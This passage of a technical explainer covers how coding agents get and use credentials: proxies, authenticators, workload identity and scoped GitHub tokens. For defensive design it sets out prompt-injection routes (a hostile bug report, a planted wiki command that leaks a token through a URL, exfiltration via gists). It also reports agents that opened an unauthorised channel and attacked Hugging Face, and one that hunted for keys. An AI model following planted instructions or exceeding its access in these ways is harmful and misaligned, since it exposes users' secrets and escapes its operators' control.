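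1. A background program, the authenticator, runs outside the agent's account or sandbox. It creates a separate hardware key for each service the agent will use.
2. Ana reads a mandate, which lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry time and the actions that need her fresh approval. She signs it with her own passkey.
3. When the agent contacts a service, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which address the signature covers. The authenticator checks the mandate, then signs a statement containing the address, the action and a one-time value from the service.
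4. If the action is on the approval list, such as publishing a package, Ana sees a summary on her phone and approves that action alone.
5. The service verifies all this and issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key.

The service also learns how well the key is protected, on a scale from AL0 (keys held in software) to AL3 (keys held in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code). A laptop would typically reach AL2, where the key is in hardware but the software around it isn't isolated.

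The design would protect Ana's cloud keys from the hostile bug report but, like any limit on credentials, would not stop a backdoor in the bug fix.

Nobody has tested this design. Ganesan has not built a full version, reports no measurements and offers only an informal security argument. Ganesan also considers five real incidents and predicts that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two. It would have blocked the Nx attack, Ganesan argues, because there would have been no credentials on disk to steal. That holds only if every service on the developer's machine has stopped relying on stored tokens.

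The weakest part on a laptop is deciding which process may ask for a signature. According to the paper, most desktop systems can't reliably prove which process made a request, so the authenticator signs only for processes it launched. Anyone with administrator rights can defeat this software check. Malware without those rights might also get a process that passes the check by starting the agent in the normal way, much as the Nx malware ran the AI tools it found. The riskiest actions would still need Ana's approval, but this protects her only if she reads what appears on her phone, and the paper says that user studies still need to establish whether people do.

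Adoption is a further obstacle because many services accept only an API key or another bearer token. For these services, the design uses a broker as a fallback. The broker obtains the token and keeps it away from the model, and the resulting actions can rate no higher than AL1.

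## Credential proxies: using a secret without holding it

The broker in Ganesan's design is a credential proxy, a process outside the agent's sandbox that adds the real credential to an outgoing request. Kasselman and colleagues' draft forbids the model from seeing credentials. A proxy also hides them from everything else in the sandbox, including the harness and any command the agent runs, so a hostile script there could read every file and variable without finding Ana's token.

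ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial on building agent platforms, shows why hiding the token from the model is not enough. If the token is in an environment variable, an attacker can plant a sentence in a wiki page telling the agent to run a command that adds the variable's value to a web address on the attacker's server. The shell fills in the value, so the token reaches the attacker's access log without the model seeing it.

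### One request, step by step

Suppose Ana's agent has fixed the bug and wants to open the pull request through GitHub's API. No two proxies work in quite the same way, so these steps combine features of several:

1. The agent finds a placeholder where the token would normally be, for example in the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and puts it in the header of its request. Some programs check what a token looks like before using it, so fnox's *Credential proxy*, the guide to a secret-management tool, lets Ana choose a placeholder that starts like a real GitHub token.
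2. The request goes to the proxy because there is no other way out. In Infisical's sandbox, macOS allows outgoing connections only to the proxy's port, and on Linux the agent has no network interface at all. The agent can't look up internet addresses either, which stops it from smuggling data out in the lookups. It gives the proxy the name of the host, and the proxy looks it up.
3. The proxy compares the request with its rules. In fnox's example, the token may accompany only GET, POST and PATCH requests, which read, create and change things, and only under one path on `api.github.com`. The proxy refuses requests to any host without a rule.
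4. The proxy gets the real token from the host keychain or another store and substitutes it for the placeholder.
5. The proxy checks that it is talking to the real GitHub and sends the request. GitHub sees a valid token and opens the pull request.
6. The proxy passes GitHub's reply back to the agent. OneCLI, a similar tool, returns replies unchanged. Docker's proxy normally alters one kind, an OAuth server's reply containing new tokens, so that the agent receives a placeholder instead.
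7. The proxy records whether it added a credential, forwarded the request untouched, blocked it or hit an error. Infisical keeps this log only if Ana asks for it, and leaves out the untouched requests unless she asks for more detail.

The second step fails on Linux machines that don't let Infisical create a private network for the agent. Infisical then prints a warning and relies on the agent's programs to use the proxy named in a setting. A program that ignores the setting connects directly. GitHub would reject the placeholder it sends, so Ana's token stays safe, but the proxy can't block or record that traffic.

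### Reading encrypted traffic

Requests to GitHub are encrypted, which makes the substitution harder. Normally a program checks the server's certificate, where a certificate authority vouches that the server is `api.github.com`, and then encrypts everything it sends so that only that server can read it. A proxy in between could see where the request was going but not the header containing the placeholder.

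Many of these tools therefore create their own certificate authority on Ana's laptop. The proxy presents the agent with a certificate for `api.github.com` signed by this local authority, decrypts the request, changes the header and sends it to GitHub over a second encrypted connection. The agent's programs must trust the local authority. Infisical sets this up through environment variables for programs such as curl and Python. On macOS, `gh` ignores those variables and uses the system's list of trusted authorities, so Infisical adds its own authority to Ana's login keychain, which requires her password once.

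Anyone who obtains the local authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. On Ana's Mac, those probably include her browser. A thief who copied the key and intercepted her connection, perhaps on public Wi-Fi, could read her mail as she read it. Infisical keeps the key in a folder that the sandbox blocks, but malware running under Ana's account outside the sandbox could probably read it. On Linux, Infisical creates a new authority for each run and holds the key only in memory. The open-source sandboxing tool nono also uses a short-lived authority and sets the agent's environment to trust it.

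The agent's programs also can't verify the real server themselves, because they receive only the proxy's certificate. If the proxy failed to verify GitHub's certificate, an impostor could collect the real token.

A proxy can avoid all this if the agent's software lets you set the address it calls. In the healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), the agent sends requests for Anthropic's API to a port on its own machine, where a helper container adds the key and forwards them. The helper doesn't need to impersonate Anthropic because the agent never tries to contact Anthropic directly.

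### Placeholders, session tokens and custodians

In Docker's sandboxes, the agent typically sees the fixed word `proxy-managed`, a placeholder that isn't secret. The proxy overwrites the credential header on any request from the sandbox to a listed domain. For GitHub, the list has six domains. The real token can come from the command `gh auth token`, which prints it. According to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, the proxy's software runs the command on the host, outside the sandbox, and keeps the result for 55 minutes by default. Every sandbox can use a stored token unless Ana limits the token to one sandbox, so by default an agent working on an unrelated project could also act on her GitHub account.

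nono instead gives the agent a random token for the session. The agent sends this where the API key would normally go, and the proxy checks it and swaps it for the key. The proxy listens on a local port that other programs on the laptop could find, and the check stops them from using Ana's key unless they also find the token. The session token is a bearer token, but only the proxy accepts it. If the agent published it in a pull request, a stranger elsewhere couldn't use it.

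With both tools, the agent still writes the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter design called SUDP. The user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out the matching operation itself. Ana's agent could not get approval for a pull request and then send a deletion, because the custodian would carry out only what she had approved. The likely drawback is that someone must define the operations in advance and Ana must approve them.

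A vault can also create a short-lived credential on demand. Infisical's proxy can request one when the agent first needs it, renew it during the run and revoke it when the agent exits normally. The agent never receives the credential, and a thief who copied it from the proxy would have little time to use it.

OpenAI has been building some of these functions into its own coding agent. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that code added to the command-line version of Codex in May 2026 lets teams write per-host rules that decrypt a request, match its method and path, and change its headers. Before that, teams had to add their own proxy if they wanted more than coarse allow-or-deny rules. For Anthropic's Claude Code, Docker offers a login flow that keeps the token on the host machine. The agent would then be unable to reach the saved login that Silverfort read from the keychain.

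### MiniScope's separation of credentials

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines a proxy with a check on each tool call. The agent first submits the calls it plans to make. MiniScope works out which permissions they need, prompts the user to approve any new ones and gives the agent a session token, which the agent attaches to every call. MiniScope forwards a call with the user's real credentials if the session's permissions cover it, and otherwise returns an "insufficient permission" error. Permissions the user granted only for the session expire when it ends.

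In this design, the agent must not hold the real credentials, because it could submit a harmless plan, collect the credentials and then use them for something else.

Zhu and colleagues define security through a game in which the attacker chooses the language model and plants data in the connected services. The system is secure if, at every step *j*, the permissions in force, *ρ*ⱼ, cover all the tool calls that the services carry out, *c*ⱼ. This guarantee holds even if the model is malicious, but it doesn't rule out harmful calls that the permissions allow. For example, if Ana has let the agent send mail, it can send her mail to a stranger.

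MiniScope made the agent 1–6% slower in tests on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. This includes the time spent working out and checking permissions, but not the time users spend approving them. Zhu and colleagues base their claim that the credentials stay separate on the system's design, and did not test it by trying to steal one.

### Logging in through a browser

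The proxies described so far put a credential in a request's header, but on most websites, a person logs in by typing a password into a form. 9to5Mac (2026) reported in July on a new integration that lets Anthropic's Claude log in to websites with passwords from 1Password, a password manager.

Suppose Ana asks Claude to fetch an invoice from her web-hosting account. When Claude reaches the login page, it asks 1Password for a login and may give a reason. 1Password treats the request as an unverified claim and shows it to Ana in its own desktop app, with a matching login already selected. She can approve that login, pick another, add more or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, she confirms her choice with a biometric check such as a fingerprint.

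1Password then sends the login, encrypted, from its desktop app to its browser extension. The extension fills it in only if the page matches a website saved with that login, so a lookalike page that fooled Claude would not receive the login. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in and submits the form. If that fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude starts reading again. Claude receives the login's title, the username, the websites saved with it and whether the attempt worked.

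The pause depends on Anthropic's software, which decides what page content reaches the model, so text planted on the page shouldn't be able to end it. 1Password also hides its buttons and suggestions in any tab an agent controls, because Claude could otherwise click a suggestion and fill in a login Ana had not approved. An approval lasts until the session ends, and the extension discards the logins within nine hours.

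1Password calls this a "zero-exposure architecture", which fairly describes how it handles the password, but the account is still exposed. After the login, the website gives the browser a cookie, which lets Claude do most of what Ana could do on the site. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts and relies on the agent's own safeguards to control its behaviour. On a web-hosting site, Claude might be able to create an API key, which the site would display on a page that Claude reads. A site that asks for the password again before creating a key offers some protection.

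1Password also accepts that malware running under Ana's account could interfere with the process, much as Anthropic argued about Claude Code's saved login. The integration works only on Macs. 1Password says the integration doesn't support passkeys and may not work with "Sign in with Google" buttons.

### What a compromised agent can still do

The container running the agent's commands doesn't hold the token, but it does hold whatever else the agent has read, so ZenML's claim that it "has nothing to leak" is too strong. The container can also send requests through the proxy, and ZenML acknowledges that the proxy adds the token to any request to an allowed host, whatever its path or method.

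The proxy would protect Ana's cloud keys from the hostile bug report, provided that the sandbox contained only placeholders for them. But the stranger could, for example, ask the agent to copy a private repository's code into a public snippet on GitHub. Checking the destination doesn't prevent this, because the stranger can read the code on a service Ana already uses. Docker's list for GitHub includes `gist.github.com`, the address for such snippets, so if Ana's token permits it, the proxy adds the token and GitHub publishes the code.

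The agent may not need a credential to leak data. By default, Infisical forwards requests to unknown hosts without adding a credential, and its sandbox lets the agent read most of the disk, so the agent could send Ana's files to a stranger's server. Ana can tell Infisical to block unknown hosts, but then she has to list every site the agent needs, including documentation sites.

Rules on methods and paths narrow what the agent can do. Without them, a proxy configured to add PocketOS's token to requests for Railway would have added it to the deletion request too. But such rules are hard to write well. fnox's example allows POST requests anywhere under a set path, and that path also covers GitHub's requests for adding a login key to a repository. If Ana's token allows that, the agent could register a key made by the stranger, who could then reach the repository without the proxy. GitHub also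 has a GraphQL interface that receives every operation at a single address, so a path rule can't separate a harmless operation from a harmful one.

The proxy in *Caging the Agents* also limits how many requests the agent can send and how large they can be. These limits would slow the theft of a large database but would not stop the agent from sending a single password or a short file.

### How a secret can get back into the sandbox

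Some websites, called echo services, return a copy of each request so that programmers can inspect it. If a proxy added Ana's token to a request for one of these sites, the reply would bring the token into the sandbox. The destination check prevents this unless an allowed service also copies the request into its reply, for example by including the request's headers in an error message. A tool that returns replies unchanged, as OneCLI does, would pass such a message to the agent.

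Where the proxy substitutes the token matters for the same reason. For credentials that users configure themselves, Docker replaces the placeholder in request headers but never in the body. If it also replaced the placeholder in the body, the agent could post a comment containing it, and GitHub would publish Ana's real token. fnox is stricter and replaces the placeholder only in the `Authorization` header. Services sometimes store or display other headers, such as the one naming the program that sent the request.

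If a program in the sandbox handles an OAuth login, the proxy must also catch the new tokens in the authorization server's reply. Docker's proxy does this only for replies in a format it supports, with the refresh token in the standard field. A kit is the package that sets up an agent or tool in Docker's sandbox, and its author can also turn off this protection with the `passthrough` setting, which lets the real tokens enter the sandbox.

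A token can leak to more places if its list of allowed destinations is long or loose. Docker lets users send a credential to every subdomain of a site with a pattern such as `**.example.com`. On a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain, that pattern would match an attacker's subdomain too. A malicious kit could also name its author's server as the destination for Ana's GitHub token, so Docker asks Ana to approve the domains the first time she runs someone else's kit.

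### Testing a proxy

Most published accounts of these tools come from the companies that make them. The most detailed test among them, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, is by researchers at Corvic and covers their company's own vault. Code in Corvic's sandbox has only the name of a connection, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests outside the sandbox.

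The researchers ran 16 checks on 27 September 2026, and all gave the expected result. The code could use the GitHub account without supplying a token, and a search of its environment variables and the usual credential folders found no secrets. Requests to three echo services returned no credentials. OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated, so the vault had not sent it the GitHub token. The successful GitHub request matters as much as the absence of leaks, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

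A second connection, to a source of economic data, failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. No secret leaked, but the mistake shows that a vault must send a key where the service expects it as well as store it safely.

This is useful evidence that the basic mechanism works, but nobody tried hard to break it. The researchers did not test redirects, where a service's reply sends the program to another address and a poorly designed proxy might forward the credential there. They also did not test OAuth refreshes, browser tools or what happens when an attacker takes over an allowed service. They suggest that the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault.

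The researchers also scored eight threats with and without the vault, rating likelihood and impact on five-point scales and multiplying the two. With the vault, the score for sending a credential to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the pattern makes sense because the vault changes where a token is stored without changing what it permits.

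### The proxy as a target

A proxy that keeps secrets from the agent also gathers them in one place. The helper container in *Caging the Agents* holds kels for Anthropic's API, GitHub, a project-management service and Google's cloud. An earlier audit had found such credentials scattered across startup scripts, configuration files and project folders. Moving them leaves less for a compromised agent to find, but an attacker who breaks into the helper gets them all. Hosted services hold the secrets of many customers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications and advised those users to replace their credentials.

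The agent on Ana's laptop might attack the proxy through the programs that supply the proxy's secrets. Docker can run a command on the host to fetch a token. If that command is a script in the project folder, the agent can edit it, and the proxy's software will run the edited version outside the sandbox with Ana's permissions. Docker starts such commands in a fresh temporary folder and tells users to keep the scripts, and anything they load, out of folders the agent can change.

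Even with a secure proxy, the agent impersonates Ana, because GitHub receives only her token. Infisical's own records also identify her by email address, because its local proxy runs under her login.

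## Giving an agent an identity of its own

While the agent impersonates Ana, GitHub has no separate record of its work and can't block it without revoking a token Ana also uses. NIST therefore argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates them. Anyone who issues such an identifier must first decide what it identifies.

### What the name refers to

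An identifier could refer to the model, the vendor's product, the copy on Ana's laptop, a single session, or a sub-agent, which another agent starts to do part of its job. It could also refer only to Ana. The right choice depends on what people want to use the identifier for.

| Purpose | Example | What they need to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The code host decides whether to accept a change | The person whose authority the agent uses and the copy she authorised; also the session, if she approved only one task |
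| Bill | The model vendor charges for the text it processed | The customer's account and the model, since prices differ |
| Investigation | A backdoor turns up in the repository | The session and any sub-agent that made the change, then the copy, the product version, the model and the person |
| Emergency stop | An agent is publishing secrets | The smallest unit that contains the fault |

The right scope for an emergency stop depends on the problem. If Ana's agent has read a hostile bug report, ending the session may be enough. Malware on her laptop is a reason to block everything that runs there, and a faulty release may justify blocking the product for all customers. A code host that knows only the product's name would have to block every customer to stop Ana's session.

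Many OAuth logins have this limitation. The sample token for Ana's task names the client as `coding-agent`, and every developer who uses the product might present the same name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the problem at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the standards community has not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. She adds that knowing which software sent a request is of little help in deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

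Investigators need the most detail about an agent's identity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The research organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised communication channel and around 700 of them joined the attack, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. A product name shared by all 1,200 would not distinguish the attackers from the other agents.

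When a vendor hosts an agent, the evidence may also be split, with the vendor holding the record of the agent's steps and the customer holding the logs of the systems it entered. The co-founder of a security company makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. The two sets of records are much easier to match if both include the same session identifier.

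### How running software gets an identity

Engineers call any running piece of software a workload. Large web services consist of many workloads that call one another, and their operators needed to tell them apart long before agents existed. One established scheme is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which Kasselman and colleagues describe as widely deployed and mature. It is easiest to follow on a server, so suppose Ana's company also runs the coding agent in a container in its own cloud, where it fixes minor bugs overnight. The agent might get its identity as follows:

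1. **Collect facts.** When the container starts, an issuing service outside it gathers facts about it, such as which machine it is on and which software image it started from. Some systems add a measurement signed by hardware or a record of where the software came from.
2. **Verify them.** The issuer compares these facts with the company's rules. One rule might say that a particular image, running on a particular group of machines, is the bug-fixing agent. For riskier work, the company can require several independent facts.
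3. **Assign an identifier.** If the facts match, the container gets the name `spiffe://ana-company.example/agents/bug-fixer`. The part before the path, `ana-company.example`, is the trust domain, the set of systems that accept identities from this issuer. The company chooses the rest.
4. **Issue a credential.** The agent receives a certificate or token that ties the name to a new private key and has an expiry time.
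5. **Renew it.** Before the credential expires, the issuer repeats the checks and supplies a new credential and key. If someone has replaced the image, the issuer can refuse, and the old credential soon stops working.

The issuer recognises the container from facts that the cloud platform reports, so the container doesn't need a stored password to obtain its first credential. An agent that searched the container for keys, as the one at PocketOS searched its machine, would find no long-lived key for this purpose. The identifier is not secret and anyone can write it in a request, so the agent has to prove that it controls the matching private key.

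### Proving the identity to a service

An agent can give this proof while setting up the encrypted connection. Normally only the server shows a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent shows one too, and each side proves that it controls its private key. This fails if a proxy ends the agent's connection and opens another to the server, as many credential proxies do, because the server then receives the proxy's certificate or none.

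The alternative is to put the proof in the request. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is developing methods for this. It also defines a general form of workload identifier, of which a SPIFFE identifier is one kind. In one of its methods, the agent proves possession of its private key with each message by sending an identity token, which contains its name and public key, and a proof token that it signs for that message. The proof token contains an audience, an expiry time, a serial number and a fingerprint of the identity token.

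Another WIMSE method has the agent sign parts of the web request. Kasselman and colleagues warn that signing the path does not protect the host name. The signature must cover the host name separately, or an attacker might be able to relay the signed request to another server. Signing also makes proxies harder to use, because a proxy that puts Ana's token into a signed header invalidates the signature.

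SPIFFE offers a simpler, short-lived bearer token, which requires no proof of possession. Someone who steals the token can use it until it expires, so a workload identity alone does not prevent the use of stolen credentials.

### The layers of the IETF draft

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines these pieces into a conceptual model it calls an Agent Identity Management System, which an organisation might build from one product or several. Each layer depends on those below it, and policy and compliance apply to the whole system.

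| Layer, from the bottom | Purpose | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names the agent | One WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a key | Short-lived certificates or identity tokens |
| Provisioning | Checks the software, then issues and renews credentials | SPIFFE or a method specific to the platform |
| Authentication | Proves the name to a service | Mutual TLS, proof tokens or signed requests |
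| Authorization | Decides what the agent may do | OAuth and its extensions |
| Monitoring and remediation | Records actions and responds to warnings | Tamper-evident logs and the OpenID Shared Signals Framework |
| Policy and compliance | Set the rules and check them against the records | No particular standard; each organisation decides |

The Shared Signals Framework lets systems alert each other to events such as the end of a session or the possible theft of a token. A service that receives such an alert should reduce or end the agent's access without waiting for the agent's credential to expire.

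The main change for Ana's company would be in how the overnight agent is authorized. The agent would prove its workload identity to the authorization server and receive an access token, so it would not need a fixed secret of its own.

The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, but this does not settle what counts as one agent. If the overnight agent starts a sub-agent in the same container to run the tests, the company could treat the two as one workload or give each its own identifier. A shared identifier is simpler to manage, but it hides which of the two made a change.

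There is another gap in how agents ask for human approval. Under the draft, Ana clicking "allow" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. The authorization server must turn her answer into a grant that others can verify. The draft suggests an existing protocol that sends a question to her phone, but says this protocol is not well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

### Are agents ordinary workloads?

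The draft is based on the argument that an agent is a workload that happens to call a language model. Kasselman made this argument to the WIMSE group on 3 June 2026, and Stride and Richer (2026) recorded the discussion in *WIMSE Interim*. He said that fear and uncertainty about AI had created an illusion that everything was new, and that people tended to invent AI protocols when they could start from existing software standards. The draft was meant to show how those standards fit together and what was missing.

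The minutes record wide support for the work but also doubts about the text. Yaron Sheffer wanted the group to take it up quickly but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He could not tell whether WIMSE's methods were enough on their own, whether OAuth was, or how the two should work together when an agent calls a tool. For example, to use the company's test server, the overnight agent could show its certificate and let the server look up what `bug-fixer` may do, or it could first exchange the certificate for an OAuth token. An engineer would need to know when to choose each. Kasselman replied that organisations often have several authorization systems already, and that the draft should leave room for them.

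Another participant asked what the requirements were and wanted the draft to cover chains of agents. Paul Carleton said that, in his experience with MCP, every conversation with enterprises included questions about authenticating agents. He asked for specific examples of deployments.

Richer, not speaking as chair, asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload. The overnight agent clearly looks like one, because it starts from a known image on machines the company controls. The comparison is less convincing for Ana's laptop agent, which shares her account and whatever software she has installed.

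The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, while agents are short-lived, update themselves and may act for many users at once. Workload identity already handles short-lived software, so that point is a weaker objection to the IETF draft. Serving many users is a real difficulty because an agent's certificate does not show whose request it is carrying out. If the overnight agent takes requests from 50 developers, each request must also carry the developer's identity and authority.

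At the June meeting, Richer said the chairs were not yet asking the group to adopt the draft, because the group had to finish other documents first. The July version was still the six engineers' own proposal, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless they update it. It is unclear whether the November meeting changed the draft's standing. Flanagan says the joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups there was still examining what an identifier should refer to, and she expects deciding when to use the mechanisms to be at least as hard as developing them.

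### The right software with hostile instructions

Attestation means collecting and checking facts about running software. It can detect that someone has replaced the agent's program, but not that a bug report has misled the model. The report changes the text the model reads but not the program, machine or account, so the issuer renews the certificate and the agent signs a harmful request with a valid key. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, describes the result as a valid identity making an authorised request.

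The Coalition for Secure AI would bind an agent's identity to the signatures of its current code and model, and check them at every critical operation. The IETF draft ties these checks to issuing and renewing credentials, so the coalition's approach would give altered software less time to act. But checking the model is difficult when a vendor hosts it, because Ana's company receives only text and must trust the vendor about which weights produced it. The checks also don't cover the agent's instructions.

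If the issuer recognises everything in the container as `bug-fixer`, a script that the agent downloads while running can also request a certificate. A check of the original image would not detect the script. The company could reduce this risk by running the agent's commands in a second container that has no identity and can't contact the issuer.

An agent with its own identity can also still use someone else's. Biometric Update reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials and shared access information. A service that accepts a copied key may attribute the action to the key's owner, even if the operator has given each agent its own identity. To benefit from separate identities, the company has to remove the old keys or put them where agents can't reach them.

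### Who vouches for a laptop?

In the company's cloud, the platform reports on the container from outside it, so the agent normally can't alter those reports. Ana's laptop usually has no such outside platform, which is why Ganesan's authenticator would sign only for processes it had launched itself.

Device-management software, which companies use to control staff laptops, was suggested at the June meeting as a source of facts about end users' machines. It could confirm that Ana's laptop belongs to the company and has the required settings. This helps keep out unknown computers, but it does not show whether a request came from the coding agent or from a script the agent had just run.

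The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes giving agents with security hardware the highest level of trust and letting those with only software enrol at a lower level. This would admit many agents that a strict hardware rule would exclude. But hardware is an imperfect guide to who is making a request. A container without its own security chip could rank below Ana's laptop, even though the container's cloud platform may have better evidence of which program is running.

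NIST says that local agents make it hard to keep a central list of agents, but expects local agents to persist, since many developers prefer to work locally. NIST recommends a hardened harness or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. A container would also help with identity, because software outside it could report on its contents, as the cloud platform does. Those reports would still depend on the security of Ana's account, since malware running as her might be able to control the container software.

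Giving an agent its own identity is even harder on people's own computers, because no company manages them. NIST notes that a business may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the agent uses the customer's login. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue agents authenticators tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

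### NIST's concept paper and design tenets

NIST's February concept paper left many of these choices open. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must include, and whether to tie that identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They listed SPIFFE as one way to identify agents, and also listed SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems.

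Removing identities matters because people may create agents without telling anyone who manages access. Desai says in PCQuest that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the company's central identity system. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, warns of the opposite problem, in which an identity outlasts its agent and somebody exploits the dormant credentials. A list of every agent and its responsible owner would address both problems, neither of which is a flaw in SPIFFE or OAuth.

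The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October 2026 and set out ten principles. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent must have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and investigators must be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access must be minimal, temporary and revocable. Humans must become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions.

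The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which addresses the weakness that attestation leaves. If a rule outside the model forbids `bug-fixer` to read cloud keys, a hostile bug report can lead the model to request them, but the request will still be denied. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

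NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Its February plan covered only agents inside enterprises and excluded external agents from untrusted sources. NIST now intends to demonstrate the tenets in consumer settings too, and to publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory. Until those demonstrations produce results, the tenets are design goals, and it is not known how much they reduce attacks or what they cost to run.

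### One lasting name or a new one for each task

Booth and colleagues also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Kasselman and colleagues want an identifier to stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity, because permissions, delegation and audit records refer to that identifier. With a lasting name, Ana's company can write one rule for `bug-fixer` and notice if it tries to open the same forbidden repository on ten nights. If each run had an unrelated name, those attempts might seem to come from ten agents.

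The Coalition for Secure AI prefers a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, which makes it easier to isolate an agent that an attacker has taken over. The company could then stop one run of `bug-fixer` while others continued. The company would also have fewer old identities to clean up if the issuer removed each one when its task ended.

The two approaches are easier to reconcile if the company distinguishes the name from the credential. `bug-fixer` can keep its name for years while using certificates that last an hour. The IETF draft lets credentials carry extra attributes, so each certificate could include a session number. Permission rules would use the lasting name, and an emergency stop could use the session number. The emergency stop works only if the services that receive the certificate also record and check the number, which adds work for each service.

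An agent with a lasting name can also keep permissions that no longer suit it. Kantara calls this "identity drift", where an agent's capabilities change but the level of trust placed in it does not. Suppose the company approved `bug-fixer` to edit code and later gave it a tool for publishing packages. Its name and permissions would stay the same, but a mistake could now affect everyone who installs those packages. If the issuer also checked the agent's list of tools, the new tool could trigger a review before the next renewal.

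When an agent acts for a person outside the company, a lasting identifier can also expose that person's private information. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, the services it contacted could combine their records and learn all of this. An issuer could instead give the agent a different identifier for each service and keep the list that connects them. The airline could still report an abusive agent, and the issuer could find its operator without telling the airline which other services the agent had used.

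## Session tokens: issue, expiry, binding and revocation

An agent that can prove its identity still needs permission to act. An authorization server can give it an access token for a single session, which covers only the repository Ana is working on and expires soon after the task ends. GitHub's installation tokens come close to this. GitHub issues them to GitHub Apps, which are programs registered under their own names. An organisation installs an app to give the app access to some or all of the organisation's repositories.

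### A token for one bug fix

Suppose Ana's company has registered its coding agent as a GitHub App and installed it on 80 repositories. Whoever holds the app's private key can get tokens for all 80, so the company keeps the key on a token service, a small server that supplies tokens for agents' sessions. Ana's session might go like this:

1. Ana starts the agent at 10:00. The credential proxy on her laptop connects to the token service and authenticates with her company login and a key in the laptop's security chip. The overnight agent in the company's cloud would use its workload identity instead.
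2. The token service checks the company's rules, which allow Ana's agent to change code and open pull requests in a repository called `billing-app`.
3. The token service signs a short statement with the app's private key, which proves to GitHub that the request comes from the app. It asks for a token limited to that repository and those permissions.
4. GitHub checks the signature and issues the token. It never grants a repository or permission that the organisation has not already given the app.
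5. The token service passes the token to the proxy, which adds it to the agent's requests. GitHub accepts the fix and the pull request, but would refuse a change to any of the other 79 repositories.
6. If the agent is still working shortly before 11:00, the proxy asks for another token, and the token service checks its rules again.
7. When the agent finishes, the proxy sends GitHub a request to cancel the token.

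In step 3, the token service sends these limits, in the format that GitHub documents:

```
{
  "repositories": ["billing-app"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

GitHub's reply, shortened and with invented values, looks like this:

```
{
  "token": "ghs_48213_eyJhbGci...",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T11:00:00Z",
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
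    "pull_requests": "write"
  },
  "repositories": [{"name": "billing-app"}]
}
```

This is narrower than the sample token in the first section, whose scope did not limit the agent to one repository. But the token service has to request the limits, because the default, as at Railway, is the broadest access. If the request leaves out the repository list, the token covers all 80 repositories, and if it leaves out the permissions, the token carries every permission the app has.

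Every installation token lasts an hour, and the request has no field for setting a shorter lifetime. If the bug fix takes ten minutes, the token stays valid after the work is done unless step 7 cancels it. GitHub also attributes the pull request to the app, so the token service has to record that Ana asked for it.

The token used to be a meaningless string of 40 characters. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began replacing it with one of about 520 characters that contains a signed JSON Web Token naming the app and the installation. Only GitHub can verify it, and GitHub tells developers not to rely on its contents or length. The change could break apps and also security tools, such as a log filter that recognises tokens by their old length and might miss the new ones.

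### Which service will accept the token

An installation token works only at GitHub, but many authorization servers issue tokens for several services. Ana's company might have one authorization server for both its test server and its payroll system. The IETF standard RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, lets a client include a `resource` field in its token request to name the service it wants to use. The authorization server can then put that service in the token's audience.

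An attacker who takes over the test server will receive a valid token with the agent's next request, but this check makes the payroll system reject it. The check doesn't help if an attacker copies a token from a log and sends it to the service it was issued for.

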